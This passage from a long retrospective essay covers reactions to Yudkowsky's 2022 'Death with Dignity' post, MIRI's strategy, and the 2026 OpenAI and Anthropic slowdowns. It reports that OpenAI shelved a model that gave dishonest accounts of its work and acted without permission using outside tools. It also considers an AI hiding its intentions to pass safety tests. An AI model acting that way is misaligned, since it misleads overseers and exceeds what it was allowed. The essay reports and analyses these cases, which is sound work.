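MIRI remained pessimistic. In the 2024 update it said its policy efforts were very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan it knew of was even less likely to. It still warned against piling up hopeful assumptions, as the post had. The post had called survival unattainable, but by the 2025 fundraiser MIRI was telling donors that the situation was not hopeless, because nobody had yet built superintelligence and humanity could still hit the brakes. One critic in a later LessWrong discussion thought MIRI and its allies should have discussed openly and at length what had gone wrong before 2022,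 instead of just changing direction. Another participant said the real difference was in MIRI's manner, since it had been willing to play along with AI companies before 2022 and criticised them openly afterwards.

### The post's forecast and the events of 2026

Yudkowsky expected managers to carry on even after a warning that their AI may be planning to kill people. No company has publicly faced that exact warning, but two slowed down in 2026 because of alignment concerns.

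On 28 September, OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) says the company had planned to release the model in October, in ChatGPT and in its coding tool Codex. Zeff (2026), in the *Wall Street Journal* report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, writes that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks alone. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest than the previous model about what it had or had not done, and more likely to go ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed the decision, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

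Staff raised a warning and managers gave up a product because of it, even though rivals were close behind. That counts against the idea that companies will always find a reason to go ahead. It is weaker evidence about the case Yudkowsky feared, because these faults showed up in ordinary tests and would have annoyed customers. An AI that hid its intentions might pass the same tests. OpenAI also cancelled only the release, not its research, and turned to improving the safety of future models that it expected to be even more capable. Yudkowsky had predicted that the troublesome signal would soon vanish. If later models score better, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether OpenAI has removed the dishonesty or only its visible signs.

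Anthropic's decision came earlier, before a model existed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the company will extend the delay if safety has not improved enough by January.

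Some commenters on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) doubted that the pause was real. One asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would now use its computers for later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause after such a public statement. A third pointed to other sacrifices, such as moving researchers from capabilities to safety.

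Even a real delay of this kind gains little time. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the six weeks postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. The simulation has wide uncertainty and measures only lost time. If Anthropic uses those weeks to make its next model noticeably safer or harder to steal, the delay could be worth much more than three days.

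Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop the next, and proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days. Lifland expects these waits to matter more, since they would apply to one model after another. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate the effect on the arrival of superintelligence:

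| Waiting period for each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

These delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had earlier hoped that pacing might gain a year or two. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the plan to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop.

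Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of AI's benefits and partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. He also writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Yudkowsky had guessed that a rival would destroy the world about a year after the careful companies held back. Amodei, who runs one of those companies, now describes a similar gap and gives it as a reason to keep going.

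One of StanislavKrym's readers defended this reasoning by supposing that AI has an 80 percent chance of turning out well if Anthropic leads and only 60 percent if somebody else does, which would make stopping alone a bad bet. The argument depends on the gap between those two numbers. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's estimate would put both near zero and see almost no benefit in Anthropic leading. Lifland, who doesn't think anyone is just a year or two from reliably aligning superintelligence, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate a slowdown with China, which is close to what the proposer wanted in 2022.

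Competition therefore remains as strong an obstacle as Yudkowsky said, but people inside the companies now say so publicly and ask for help. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal tools for slowing everyone together. Two months later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence. Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026) reports that offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, similar to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. In 2022 the commenters had been unsure whether any politician would take such an idea seriously. The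 bill shows that at least two do, though it is still far from the binding international agreement that MIRI thinks necessary.

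## Whether it should have been said, and said as a joke

Yudkowsky expected the post to upset people and spent part of it defending his decision to speak. He rejected comforting lies, even if they would keep the public calm and supporters generous. He argued that when good people lie, their words stop carrying information, and they can no longer coordinate with others or among themselves.

One reader thought this misused information theory, which measures how far a message reduces the listener's uncertainty. Someone who usually tells the truth is still informative. If someone answers yes-or-no questions truthfully nine times out of ten, and the listener has no idea of the answers beforehand, each reply carries about 0.53 bits, compared with 1 bit from someone who never lies. Pablo Repetto added that people often fail to notice a lie, and that nobody would refuse to do business with a man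 because he had lied to his child about the death of the family dog.

Alex Vermillion defended Yudkowsky with an analogy to asking prisoners on death row whether they are innocent. Guilty and innocent prisoners have the same reason to say yes, so the answer is no evidence of innocence, however truthful they have been about everything else. Similarly, people who will lie when the stakes are high enough can't be trusted when they talk about AI, because saving the world could justify almost any lie. This argument is stronger than Yudkowsky's because it holds even if people forgive small lies. It still explains why nobody could rely on MIRI's statements about AI, the subject on which MIRI most needs to be believed, if it were willing to lie.

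People can avoid lying by keeping quiet. A commenter called TAG pointed out that honesty is different from frankness, and that good public relations doesn't require lies. Another, jeronimo196, replied that good public relations does require a filter between what people believe and what they say. Yudkowsky had used such a filter himself when he declined to name years for AGI, partly because he had found thinking about such dates bad for his mental health.

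Yudkowsky therefore needed another reason to publish. His earlier efforts to avoid panicking people had failed, so there were no plans left for a panic to disrupt. He also thought that if humanity did survive, it would be partly because people had talked openly about the danger, even at the risk of frightening some of them. This was a guess at the time, and the public response to the warnings of 2023 gives it some support. But those warnings mostly asked for action, while his post said that action would fail.

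### Readers who valued the frankness

One reader wrote that seeing so many upvotes on the post "makes me feel like I'm going crazy". They had not enjoyed the post, did not expect it to make them happier or more productive, and asked those who had upvoted it to explain why.

Many of those who answered had upvoted the post for its candour. Rob Bensinger mainly liked that it encouraged people to say plainly how they think the world works. Another reader admitted to a bias towards truth whatever the consequences. Someone who disagreed with Yudkowsky about half the time, including on fundamental questions, strongly upvoted the post anyway, reasoning that his attitude offers the best chance if he is right about the danger and does no harm if he is wrong. Another thought Yudkowsky had been holding back his views, and that other people could now respond to them and influence him.

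Some of this support was lukewarm. A reader who had seen Yudkowsky's private list of reasons for pessimism found the post so opaque that they were not sure it did more good than harm. Another reader took a long time to work out whether the post contained his actual views or the views he expected to hold in some possible future, and so hesitated to call it candid.

The frankness spread to the replies. One participant asked people to downvote less freely, so that nobody would feel pressure to shape their thoughts for approval. The commenter Yitz began upvoting comments despite disagreeing with them, and Lone Pine reported being annoyed enough by the post to become more candid. Vanessa Kosoy, the mathematician who was more hopeful about alignment, had a smaller version of Yudkowsky's problem. She worried that being frank about her values might weaken an ethos that moves people to do good. She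 still said that real human values are very far from utilitarianism, the view that everyone's welfare counts equally, and that she would not accept a year of torture for an astronomically small improvement in humanity's chances.

### The case for more care

A commenter who also valued honesty expected the post to harm some readers psychologically and to make it harder to work with people outside the community, who do not value radical honesty in the same way. The commenter thought people should be realistic about these downsides, but did not conclude that Yudkowsky should have stayed silent. After some argument, the commenter agreed that Yudkowsky was very good at persuading readers who already leaned towards rationalism, but was concerned about everybody else, especially intelligent people in positions of power.

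Yudkowsky's standing made the harm more likely. Another critic pointed out that many readers regard him as an authority, and knew of three people who had each lost most of a day or more trying to get the post out of their heads. A newcomer who opened the post after recognising his name from the Sequences asked whether there was really no hope of survival. Bensinger replied that this overstated Yudkowsky's argument, which was that success looked very hard, not impossible, and recommended several long texts on why people worry. Another reader thought anyone who asked this deserved an answer of about three paragraphs, and wrote one.

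The newcomer's confusion supports DPiepgrass's complaint that Yudkowsky had published a frightening conclusion in this post without the argument for it. DPiepgrass made the same complaint about *AGI Ruin*. That post did not appear until June, so for two months most people could only trust Yudkowsky or ignore him.

A commenter called Jiro asked whether Yudkowsky would admit that he had overestimated the danger if two years passed without serious trouble from AI. Yudkowsky answered that he put well over half his probability on it taking longer than that. Jiro then asked him to name any number of years, arguing that a forecaster who names none can exaggerate the urgency at no risk. Another reader promised to concede if both of them were still alive and free in twenty years, but Jiro replied that Yudkowsky was the one who had made the prediction and was being treated as an authority.

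Chris_Leong agreed that people should change their minds if the prediction has not come true after a long time, but doubted that Yudkowsky should stake his reputation on a date. Doing so would make only a few more people concerned about safety now, and could lose many more if he later had to recant. Yudkowsky had also predicted that humanity would fail to align AGI without saying by what year, so the absence of disaster before AGI arrives is only weak evidence against him. Jiro's demand is therefore fairer as a test of Yudkowsky's claims about urgency than of his forecast of failure.

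### Deniability and the standard of proof

Evan Gaensbauer, who strongly downvoted the post, suspected that it was published on April Fools' Day to give Yudkowsky and MIRI plausible deniability for claims that were extreme and, in Gaensbauer's view, poorly supported. Gaensbauer also noticed that the post announced a new strategy without saying what MIRI would do differently. MIRI depends on supporters who need to understand what it is doing, so Gaensbauer asked its leaders, Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, for an explanation separate from Yudkowsky's writing.

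Bensinger replied in the comment that identified the title and the last answer as the only jokes. Yudkowsky and Soares had both endorsed the comment, which removed most of the deniability. Gaensbauer thanked him, but wasn't surprised that readers were confused if even a colleague was giving his best guess about which parts were serious. He thought several of Bensinger's statements, such as that MIRI's researchers don't need approval from Yudkowsky or Soares to choose their own directions, might have saved MIRI a lot of trouble if it had made them months earlier. Bensinger thought MIRI had said similar things in public several times, but agreed that a post collecting them was overdue.

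Bensinger also thought Gaensbauer was asking people to meet a higher bar before sharing a high p(doom) than before sharing a low one. He argued that both are factual claims about the world, and that an ideal reasoner would examine an optimist as sceptically as a pessimist. He feared that a stricter rule for bad news would lead people to censor themselves.

As a principle about evidence, this is hard to dispute. Somebody who starts from even odds needs 6.63 bits of evidence to reach a p(doom) of 99 percent and the same amount to reach 1 percent, so an optimist who is nearly certain needs as much evidence as Yudkowsky does. But conclusions that require equally strong evidence may still require different care in presentation. A doctor needs good evidence to call a disease harmless or fatal, but prepares differently to tell a patient that it is fatal.

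Gaensbauer denied asking for a higher bar, and objected that Yudkowsky had announced an extreme estimate without explaining his reasons or what had changed his mind. Yudkowsky also seemed to think that nearly all other alignment research would fail, but he had not said what the people doing it should do instead, and some of them felt abandoned. Bensinger answered with suggestions, including looking for ways to make AI systems easier to understand and trying to resolve the field's main disagreements. By the end, Gaensbauer thought MIRI's strategy was still changing and no longer suspected that it was incoherent. Gaensbauer added that MIRI should not necessarily have to correct every reader who took a remark out of context, but that misunderstandings made it harder for MIRI to coordinate with the rest of the field. Yudkowsky had himself given coordination as his reason for honesty.

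Some people came away with the lasting misunderstanding that MIRI had given up. A MIRI employee later complained that this required believing about four false things at once. The employee argued that if GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, paused its donations to look for a better method, nobody would say it had given up on poverty. The comparison is reasonable, but the post's title encouraged two of the false beliefs by calling an attitude a strategy and attributing one man's view to the whole institute.

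### Whether "April Fools" was a lie

A commenter accused Yudkowsky of breaking his own rule against lying by calling the post a joke and a preview of what he might say in more desperate times. The commenter would consider this a lie if Yudkowsky already thought things were that desperate and didn't clear it up. There were grounds for suspicion, because Yudkowsky had described the situation as incredibly grim the previous November, and Soares had written that he knew of no plan with much hope of a very good future.

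Yudkowsky replied that a person lies only if they intend to deceive. He argued that saying he is a teapot, when everybody knows he isn't, is different from misrepresenting whether one has a sexually transmitted disease. He thought this doubly true on April 1, which he considered a good day for saying things that can only be said in literally false words.

Ordinary speech supports him up to a point. *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful*, an essay about lying in general, gives the example of a study group that has covered a lot of material. If one member says, "Look how far we've come today!", the words are literally false, since the group has been in the same room the whole time, but nobody objects because every fluent speaker understands them.

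The teapot defence therefore depends on what readers understood, and the commenter asked Yudkowsky what everyone was supposed to know. On April Fools' Day, a person can say something false as a joke. But if they then announce "April fools" and claim to be telling the truth, they are saying that the joke is over. A false statement after that is still a lie if some listeners could reasonably believe it.

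Some readers could not tell whether the post was a joke. When the commenter asked whether more than 90 percent of readers would have recognised the reassurance as false, johnlawrenceaspden, who was unsure, replied that perhaps the post really was an April Fools' joke. AprilSR suspected that the post was a little bleaker than Yudkowsky's real view and that the line about a preview was roughly true. Bensinger said the line was false. Jeffrey Ladish guessed in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* that Yudkowsky had exaggerated only slightly, if at all. Another commenter, lc, took the post as entirely serious and the date as "diplomatic cover".

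Yudkowsky comes off worse under other definitions of lying. *on lies and liars*, which is also about lying in general, counts a statement as a lie if it predictably makes people more wrong, whether or not the speaker meant to deceive them. By that definition, the reassurance was a lie to anyone who believed it, and Yudkowsky could have predicted that some people would. Vermillion, who had defended Yudkowsky's argument for honesty, was surprised that he excused a false statement after once working so hard to find a way never to lie. Vermillion compared the joke to titling an article in a code that only people with the codebook could read.

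One reader suggested, more sympathetically, that Yudkowsky had used the April Fools' Day date to give people an excuse to dismiss him if they needed to for their psychological health. The reader called this "collusion" rather than lying, and compared it to helping a cook believe that you enjoyed the meal because the cook would rather believe it. A lie usually serves the speaker at the listener's expense, whereas collusion gives the listener what they want.

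The wording of the post supports this reading. Just before the last exchange, Yudkowsky writes that one should offer the story's antagonists, meaning people who might panic, an easy line of retreat. He expects that those who take it will be happier, more productive and less disruptive. This is hard to reconcile with his warning, a little earlier, against deceiving people for their own good. In his defence, he also tells readers to choose what to believe by finding out what is true, so only someone who ignores that advice can take the line of retreat. But readers who are frightened, or who take him literally, may not notice his sarcasm.

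Bensinger came to think the title was a mistake. He had complained about it before the post went up, though he told Yudkowsky that he would rather see it published with a bad title than not at all. He wrote that telling readers to expect a joke was too confusing. The April Fools' exchange at the end bothered him less, but he thought the line about a preview was also a mistake because it sounded too plausible. A few months later he agreed with Devin Kalish, who had objected to the word "dignity", that Yudkowsky should not have framed the post as an April Fools' piece. He assumed that Yudkowsky had not expected such a large effect, because Yudkowsky had said much the same in a widely read transcript the previous November.

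A clearer title would have prevented much of this argument but probably not much of the distress. A reader named Kenny found the post perfectly clear and still expected it to ruin the day.

### The fear of desperate acts

Yudkowsky had conceded that frankness might also drive some readers to desperate acts, and he used his example of robbing a bank for charity to guard against this. Some people immediately think of the cost of insurance, the chance of getting caught and the damage to trust between strangers. Others count only the money reaching the poor as a consequence, and treat everything else as an objection to judging actions by their consequences. Yudkowsky told the second group to stop making such calculations and ask themselves informally whether something is good or bad behaviour. Otherwise they would end up like a film villain whose grand plan the audience knows will fail.

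At least one reader could not see how to show that even robbing banks is wrong in general by its consequences alone. The reader also mentioned that a trusted friend might once have robbed one.

Yudkowsky said he was relatively safe to be near while the world was ending, because he was sure that no unethical act would save it. "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure," he wrote. But he would not promise to behave nicely by everyone else's definition. When the imagined reader said that some of his fans seemed less safe, he replied that he had failed to teach them what he knows, and that with hindsight he would have warned them not to try.

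Yudkowsky's argument restrains people who believe, as he does, that humanity will almost certainly die and that no drastic act can prevent it. Someone who accepts the first belief but rejects the second may become more dangerous, because they now think there is little left to lose. Yudkowsky tried to address this by arguing that people who put their faith in desperate schemes nearly always misjudge them, but a person with such a scheme is unlikely to believe that either.

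The commenter rank-biserial, who proposed stopping chip production through mass propaganda, came close to this position. He asked about long shots that people had previously rejected as too risky, on the grounds that "a cornered rat should always fight". Yudkowsky preferred long shots that would not destroy the remaining hope if they failed. After rank-biserial conceded that the odds were low, Yudkowsky restated the plan as doing something bad and then almost certainly dying anyway, even if it worked. He advised rank-biserial to step back and not damage the reputations of people who were gathering resources and watching for a real opportunity.

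Rank-biserial then suggested enhancing human intelligence, and Yudkowsky was willing to see someone start, though he doubted there was time. The next proposal was to pair researchers and have one control an electrode in the pleasure centre of the other's brain. The commenter jayterwahl joked that this would help AI safety by quickly producing examples of badly designed rewards. Elsewhere in the thread, rank-biserial imagined that a third world war might be useful if each side destroyed the other's data centres and chip factories. Someone replied that a war would instead make governments take AI seriously and spend trillions of dollars racing to build it first. That reply illustrates Yudkowsky's point better than the bank robbery does, because the war could bring about the outcome it was meant to prevent.

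A commenter called jbash distrusted this style of argument, thinking that people often talk about unintended consequences because breaking a moral rule makes them uncomfortable, and that they stop looking for further effects once they reach the answer they want. It would be more honest, in jbash's view, to admit that they are following the rule. If jbash is right, the rule may be a better safeguard than the calculation, since a clever person can usually find a calculation that justifies breaking the rule. UHMWPE-UwU expected the danger to grow as AGI came closer, because people terrified of death might risk something worse than extinction to avoid dying.

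*Death and Desperation*, a later LessWrong post, raises the possibility of violence. Yudkowsky had recommended dignity partly to restrain drastic acts, but the writer feared that the phrase "death with dignity" was making some people desperate. The community teaches its members that they can make a difference if they do something, which the writer considered generally good because it had led many of them into safety research. But for somebody who thinks their family is about to die, "do something" can become a war cry. Bombing an OpenAI data centre might then look like the only hope left, even if it would probably achieve nothing. The writer worried most about lonely, anxious or depressed people who dreamed of becoming humanity's saviour.

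The post describes a fear and cites no attack or plot. It had a score of −3 after five votes when one reader strongly upvoted it for raising an important point. The reader argued that the community should direct its more volatile members towards something productive. Asked how, a participant suggested supporting psychologically vulnerable people or giving them ways to help others, but was not sure what that would look like.

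## What readers say it did to them: despair, withdrawal and new work

Readers reported effects milder than the violence some critics feared. They cried, went drinking, lost a day's work, changed their career plans or began to study alignment. Nearly all of the evidence is personal testimony, much of it first reactions posted under pseudonyms.

### Distress and how people coped

One reader wrote that the post had made them cry. They cited this in asking the community for guidance on living with the idea that humanity is doomed. AI researchers face that idea every day, and the reader guessed that it hurts between 10 and 40 percent of them "pretty badly". If so, better guidance could make the field much more productive. But the reader suspected that such guidance would be hard to work out, and did not want the community to put much into trying.

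One reader reminded everyone, but mostly themselves, that people can face reality without making themselves miserable. Another answered that "the anime protagonist" had just announced that there was no hope, and said they couldn't turn the feeling off and were going drinking. Someone replied that feeling terrible while still living in reality might be the best this person could manage, but that drinking until the end of the world probably wasn't, since Yudkowsky had said that dignity does not mean giving up.

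Another participant doubted that the post had demotivated anybody, arguing that people should find dying with personal dignity easier to work on than saving the world because it is within their control. A commenter called Mawrak offered a counterexample, reporting no motivation to work on a problem while doomed to fail at it and saying that in that case they "might just go full hedonist". Mawrak added that nobody is interested in working on "dying with dignity", but another reader replied that they personally were.

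In what appears to be a second comment, Mawrak called the post extremely depressing and wondered whether to turn to hedonism right away. By the end of the comment, Mawrak felt better, having decided that nobody can accurately predict events more than three years ahead and that the most important discussions would begin when early AGI was close. Mawrak recovered by rejecting Yudkowsky's forecast, without adopting the attitude Yudkowsky recommended to people who accept it.

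The three people who struggled to stop thinking about the post lost about a day to it, but Devin Kalish was still citing the harm in July, more than three months later.

Other readers took it calmly. One felt better for reading something so frank. Another sent the post to their father, who did not know why anyone worries about AGI. He replied that no one gets out alive and that his child should pray, which somehow helped. A third reader had done most of their grieving before April 2022. Their earliest memory was of crying at age three after learning that they would die. As a teenager they had hoped that technology, including AGI, would extend human life, and they cried harder than ever when they concluded that alignment was too difficult for that. The outcome in the post was not much worse than what they had expected at three, though they would be disappointed to miss a normal lifetime of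 70 or 80 years.

The post's effect is hard to separate from that of expecting a catastrophe, which people can come to do in many ways. In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, a new parent writes that he cannot promise his daughter even an adolescence. In a letter to the child, his wife hopes they can at least give her a good childhood and "a house filled with love". Parents who expect a catastrophe would probably suffer whatever slogan they had heard.

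The rival slogan can do harm too. One LessWrong writer worried about people who write off every future in which alignment fails and play only for the ones they can still win. This works in a card game because players who lose can go back to their friends, their music and the rest of their lives, but someone who treats their whole life as the game has nothing to go back to. As their hope declines, they let themselves care about less and less of the future, and the writer thought that in extreme cases this could make them want to end their life. Jeffrey Ladish had recommended looking for outs partly because it kept him engaged, so the same habit seems to energise some people and exhaust others.

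The reader who had cried got a reply from Portia, a member of Scientist Rebellion, a group of scientists who protest over climate change. Portia said depression had paralysed so many activists that it became one of the main threats to their work. The movement now runs training sessions on the problem. Members ask themselves which activities have drained or energised them, and how their work would have to change for them to continue for at least another decade. Portia said this was working, and that people do not need optimism to find the kind of hope that leads to action.

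That supports Yudkowsky's view that people can stay motivated without believing they will win, though Portia gave no figures. Climate activists may also have an easier task, because each tenth of a degree of warming they prevent reduces the harm, while somebody who raises the chance of surviving AI from 1 to 2 percent will most likely see no benefit.

The guess of 10 to 40 percent was the best estimate anyone in these discussions had of the scale of the distress. Rob Bensinger surveyed 44 researchers in 2021, before the post, and asked about probabilities rather than mood. Measuring the post's effect would have required asking the same alignment workers about their morale before and after April 2022, and no such survey seems to exist.

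### People who withdrew

Yudkowsky was one of the people doing less. He did not regret having burned himself out to some degree, and he had never meant to keep up that pace forever. He had "borrowed against [his] future" while the odds looked better, and he felt he could now be a little kind to himself.

A reader tried to console Yudkowsky by comparing his position to the film *Groundhog Day*, whose hero relives one day until he gets it right. Yudkowsky replied that he had found some comfort in not seeing how he could have won even with one restart. He thought that he, Nate Soares or Paul Christiano could each solve alignment with unlimited restarts. Another reader hoped he would keep training new researchers and not become a hermit. He did not withdraw, and later campaigned for a moratorium.

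The clearest case of the post turning people away involves a commenter called joraine, who was finishing a computer science degree at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with two friends. All three had seriously considered working on AI, but according to joraine, the post had "singlehandedly convinced two of us", joraine included, not to work on AI or alignment. They reasoned that if Yudkowsky was right, they had no hope of helping. Their only hope was that he was wrong, in which case the field was either somewhat ridiculous or easily solved.

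Christiano told joraine that this left out the most likely possibility. He said that many people in the field, including a plurality of those with meaningful experience of AI, thought Yudkowsky wildly overconfident, so one could reject his estimate and still regard alignment as a hard and important problem. He also said that assuming the problem away was an extreme example of the habit the post attacks. Bensinger added that a low chance of success is not a negligible one. He advised the students to build their own understanding of the risk, especially if they had been relying on other people's. They had been doing so at least in part, as joraine later described AI safety as something that smart people like Yudkowsky mention.

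Oliver Habryka, who leads the team that runs LessWrong, worried instead about well-intentioned people going into AI without a plan for making it safer, because ordinary work in the field would probably speed up a dangerous technology. By his standard, two students who gave up on alignment did less damage if they gave up on AI too. It isn't clear that they did, since in a later comment joraine was still choosing between a cryptocurrency company and a master's degree in AI.

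Richard_Kennaway, who upvoted the post, had also decided not to work on alignment. He said he would if he had an idea that could survive the objections he imagined Yudkowsky making. Since he had none, he wrote, "I only cultivate my garden". He declined Chris_Leong's suggestion of an introductory course. The post may not have affected his decision, since he already shared Yudkowsky's low opinion of much existing research.

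None of these people had a job in alignment. Public accounts by established researchers who quit and blamed the post, or MIRI's pessimism in general, are hard to find. This is only weak evidence that few quit for that reason, since people who leave a field have little reason to explain why on its forum. The researchers who stayed may also have been hard to discourage. One commenter, who was already pessimistic when entering the field, did not expect a little more pessimism to make any difference.

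### Whether quitting makes sense at very long odds

One reader thought it more dignified to abandon futile work. Bensinger replied that giving up was an arithmetic error. He conceded that it can feel right when what is at stake is ten, a hundred or a thousand times more valuable than what one sacrifices. But he thought the long-term future was worth more than that by a margin too large for people to feel.

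Suppose a good future would contain a trillion people who each live 80 years, and a researcher sacrifices ten good years to the work. Measured in expected years of life, the sacrifice is worthwhile if it raises the chance of that future by more than about one in eight trillion. *EU Maximizing in a Gloomy World* argues similarly that even if humanity is probably doomed, trying hard may do as much good, on average, as saving one planet's civilisation. If a surviving humanity would settle a billion planets, for example, raising its chance of survival by one in a billion would be enough. The author, who learned the argument from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, advises people who have just become much gloomier to let themselves feel upset and then carry on as before, because feeling bad about things they cannot change does not help.

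Vanessa Kosoy rejected utilitarianism in her reply to Bensinger's argument. She said she would choose her own child over a network of civilisations that she had never heard of and never would. She was more hopeful than Yudkowsky, but said she might have given up alignment research if she had believed his apparent odds.

Bensinger agreed that his values differed from utilitarianism in many ways, such as his caring more about his friends than about strangers. Yet he thought he would accept a year of torture to create ten planets of thriving civilisations, and that if his nerve failed, he would take a pill that gave him the resolve. A tiny chance of filling the universe with them tempted him less, but he attributed this to difficulty imagining large numbers and an irrational attachment to certainty. Kosoy doubted that he would take the pill. She suspected that people often talk about resolve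 to explain away the gap between what they say they want and what they choose.

Another reader would have accepted the torture to save ten existing planets but not to create ten new ones, since nobody suffers by not being born. This objection removes most of Bensinger's trillions of people from the calculation, leaving the roughly eight billion now alive. Saving them is still an enormous good, but a person could reasonably stop trying at much less extreme odds.

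A commenter called jbash also cared much less than others about a vast future, and denied that this was an arithmetic error. To test this, Jalex S asked whether jbash would give up a billion dollars to raise the chance that civilisation lasts a thousand years from one in ten million to one in a million. jbash said yes, partly because the only interesting use for so much money would be to influence the future anyway. But jbash would not spend the rest of a working life on anything unenjoyable, even for a billion dollars. At about 60, with a child, no idea how to solve alignment and no reason to expect a special talent for it, jbash preferred enjoying life, which "is something you can do with relative certainty". People may therefore value the future highly and still decline to work on it if they doubt that their own work would help.

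The commenter lexande objected that Bensinger's reasoning was a case of Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises a reward so enormous that its size outweighs your near-certainty that he is lying. Anyone who always multiplies value by probability has to hand over the wallet. People used to make the same complaint about AI safety, and its defenders could fairly reply that the risk from AI is not small. According to lexande, that reply fails if the chance of preventing the disaster is tiny.

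Bensinger replied that the original puzzle was about hypotheses whose value grows much faster than their probability shrinks. Under a common rule for judging hypotheses, each extra bit needed to describe one halves its probability, but a few extra symbols can describe an unimaginably larger number of lives. The strangest hypotheses then determine every decision. A chance of one in twenty or one in a thousand does not cause this problem. He agreed that people should give up on the long-term future if the odds fell far enough, but he did not think they realistically could. He thought a chance of one in a hundred was obviously much too high for humanity to stop trying.

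The two were closer than they first seemed. For altruistic decisions, lexande wanted to give less weight to outcomes so unlikely that one would not expect anything like them in all of human history. For alignment, this meant a chance of about one in a thousand, and lexande withdrew the objection for anyone who put the chance of success above 1 percent. Yudkowsky did not specify what he meant by "0%", so it was unclear whether the objection applied to his estimate.

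When lc asked whether voting is also a Pascal's mugging, lexande said that it generally is not. One vote almost never decides an election, but a voter belongs to a large group that has a good chance of winning together. By this reasoning, a researcher should consider the whole field's chance of success rather than their own chance of making the decisive discovery. If the field is unlikely to solve alignment, then working on it is a Pascal's mugging for everyone involved.

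Lexande also compared alignment with ordinary charity. If spending ten billion dollars lowered the chance of ten billion deaths by one in ten thousand, it would save a million lives on average, at $10,000 each. Lexande considered this worse value than the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets. The comparison leaves out future generations, so it depends on the disputed question of whether unborn people count. A reader who doesn't count them could accept the calculation and leave alignment for malaria work out of concern for others.

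Yudkowsky had offered a reason to continue that does not depend on these sums. He wrote that somebody who earns humanity one more point of dignity dies with a hundred points personally, so they can take pride in having helped even if humanity fails. This might persuade someone like jbash, who wants a reasonably certain good, if they find dignity as satisfying as enjoyment.

Under Yudkowsky's definition, work earns dignity only if it might succeed. One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that people can be at peace while working hard against a doom they believe they cannot affect at all, but such work does not meet this definition.

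### Readers who took up alignment

Some readers reacted in the opposite way from joraine. A commenter called P. had read the post together with a report from Christiano's research group on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows. P. thought the report's plan for using a solution would not work, concluded that "we actually have no idea what to do", and decided to try to solve alignment. Another reader had the same experience and resolved to reorganise their life somewhat radically. Aditya had also realised that the problem could not be left to the experts. He did not find the post demotivating, since Yudkowsky "is not a god", and he was rather happy to have a chance of literally saving the world.

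The post discouraged these readers from relying on MIRI, but not from working on the problem. They had seen little reason to get involved while they assumed that capable people had it under control. The students at MIT took the same news as an expert verdict on whether anyone could succeed. How readers responded may have depended on which of these messages they took from the post.

The commitments were mostly modest. P. planned to spend four days that month thinking about how to express human values mathematically. After that, P. expected alignment to be a hobby, because P. lived in Europe and knew of no alignment organisations there. Chris_Leong replied that this would probably change within a year or two, and suggested that P. help teach an introductory course or host dinners for people interested in alignment.

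Chris_Leong did much of this informal recruiting under the post. When a commenter called hath offered charisma and some programming experience, Chris_Leong asked them to name five or six ways a conference on AI safety could do more harm than good. Hath answered, among other things, that a charismatic speaker might draw money away from better projects and that a bus crash might kill several important researchers. Chris_Leong was impressed and recommended that hath help build the movement but avoid events too ambitious for their abilities.

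A newcomer called birdy, who was still a minor, thought it extremely important that people keep trying to see the world as it is, even if it is doomed. After somebody mentioned the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for high-school students, birdy reported having applied. When johnlawrenceaspden suggested getting onto a course for adults by lying about birdy's age or just not mentioning it, birdy had firm rules against lying but was willing to consider leaving the age out.

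One reader, deepy, who had a well-paid job, said the post made both AI safety work and despair more attractive. Deepy was motivated by the prospect of family, friends and future children dying early, and thought looking for ways to prevent this was more worthwhile than the job. If the chance of success turned out to be literally zero, deepy would probably go into art instead.

The testimony shows that the post pushed some readers toward new work and others toward quitting, but few of them came back to say what they had done. Resolutions of either kind are easy to abandon when made in the first days after a shocking announcement, so four days of thinking in April are weak evidence of what these readers did with their careers.

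### How many newcomers the post brought in

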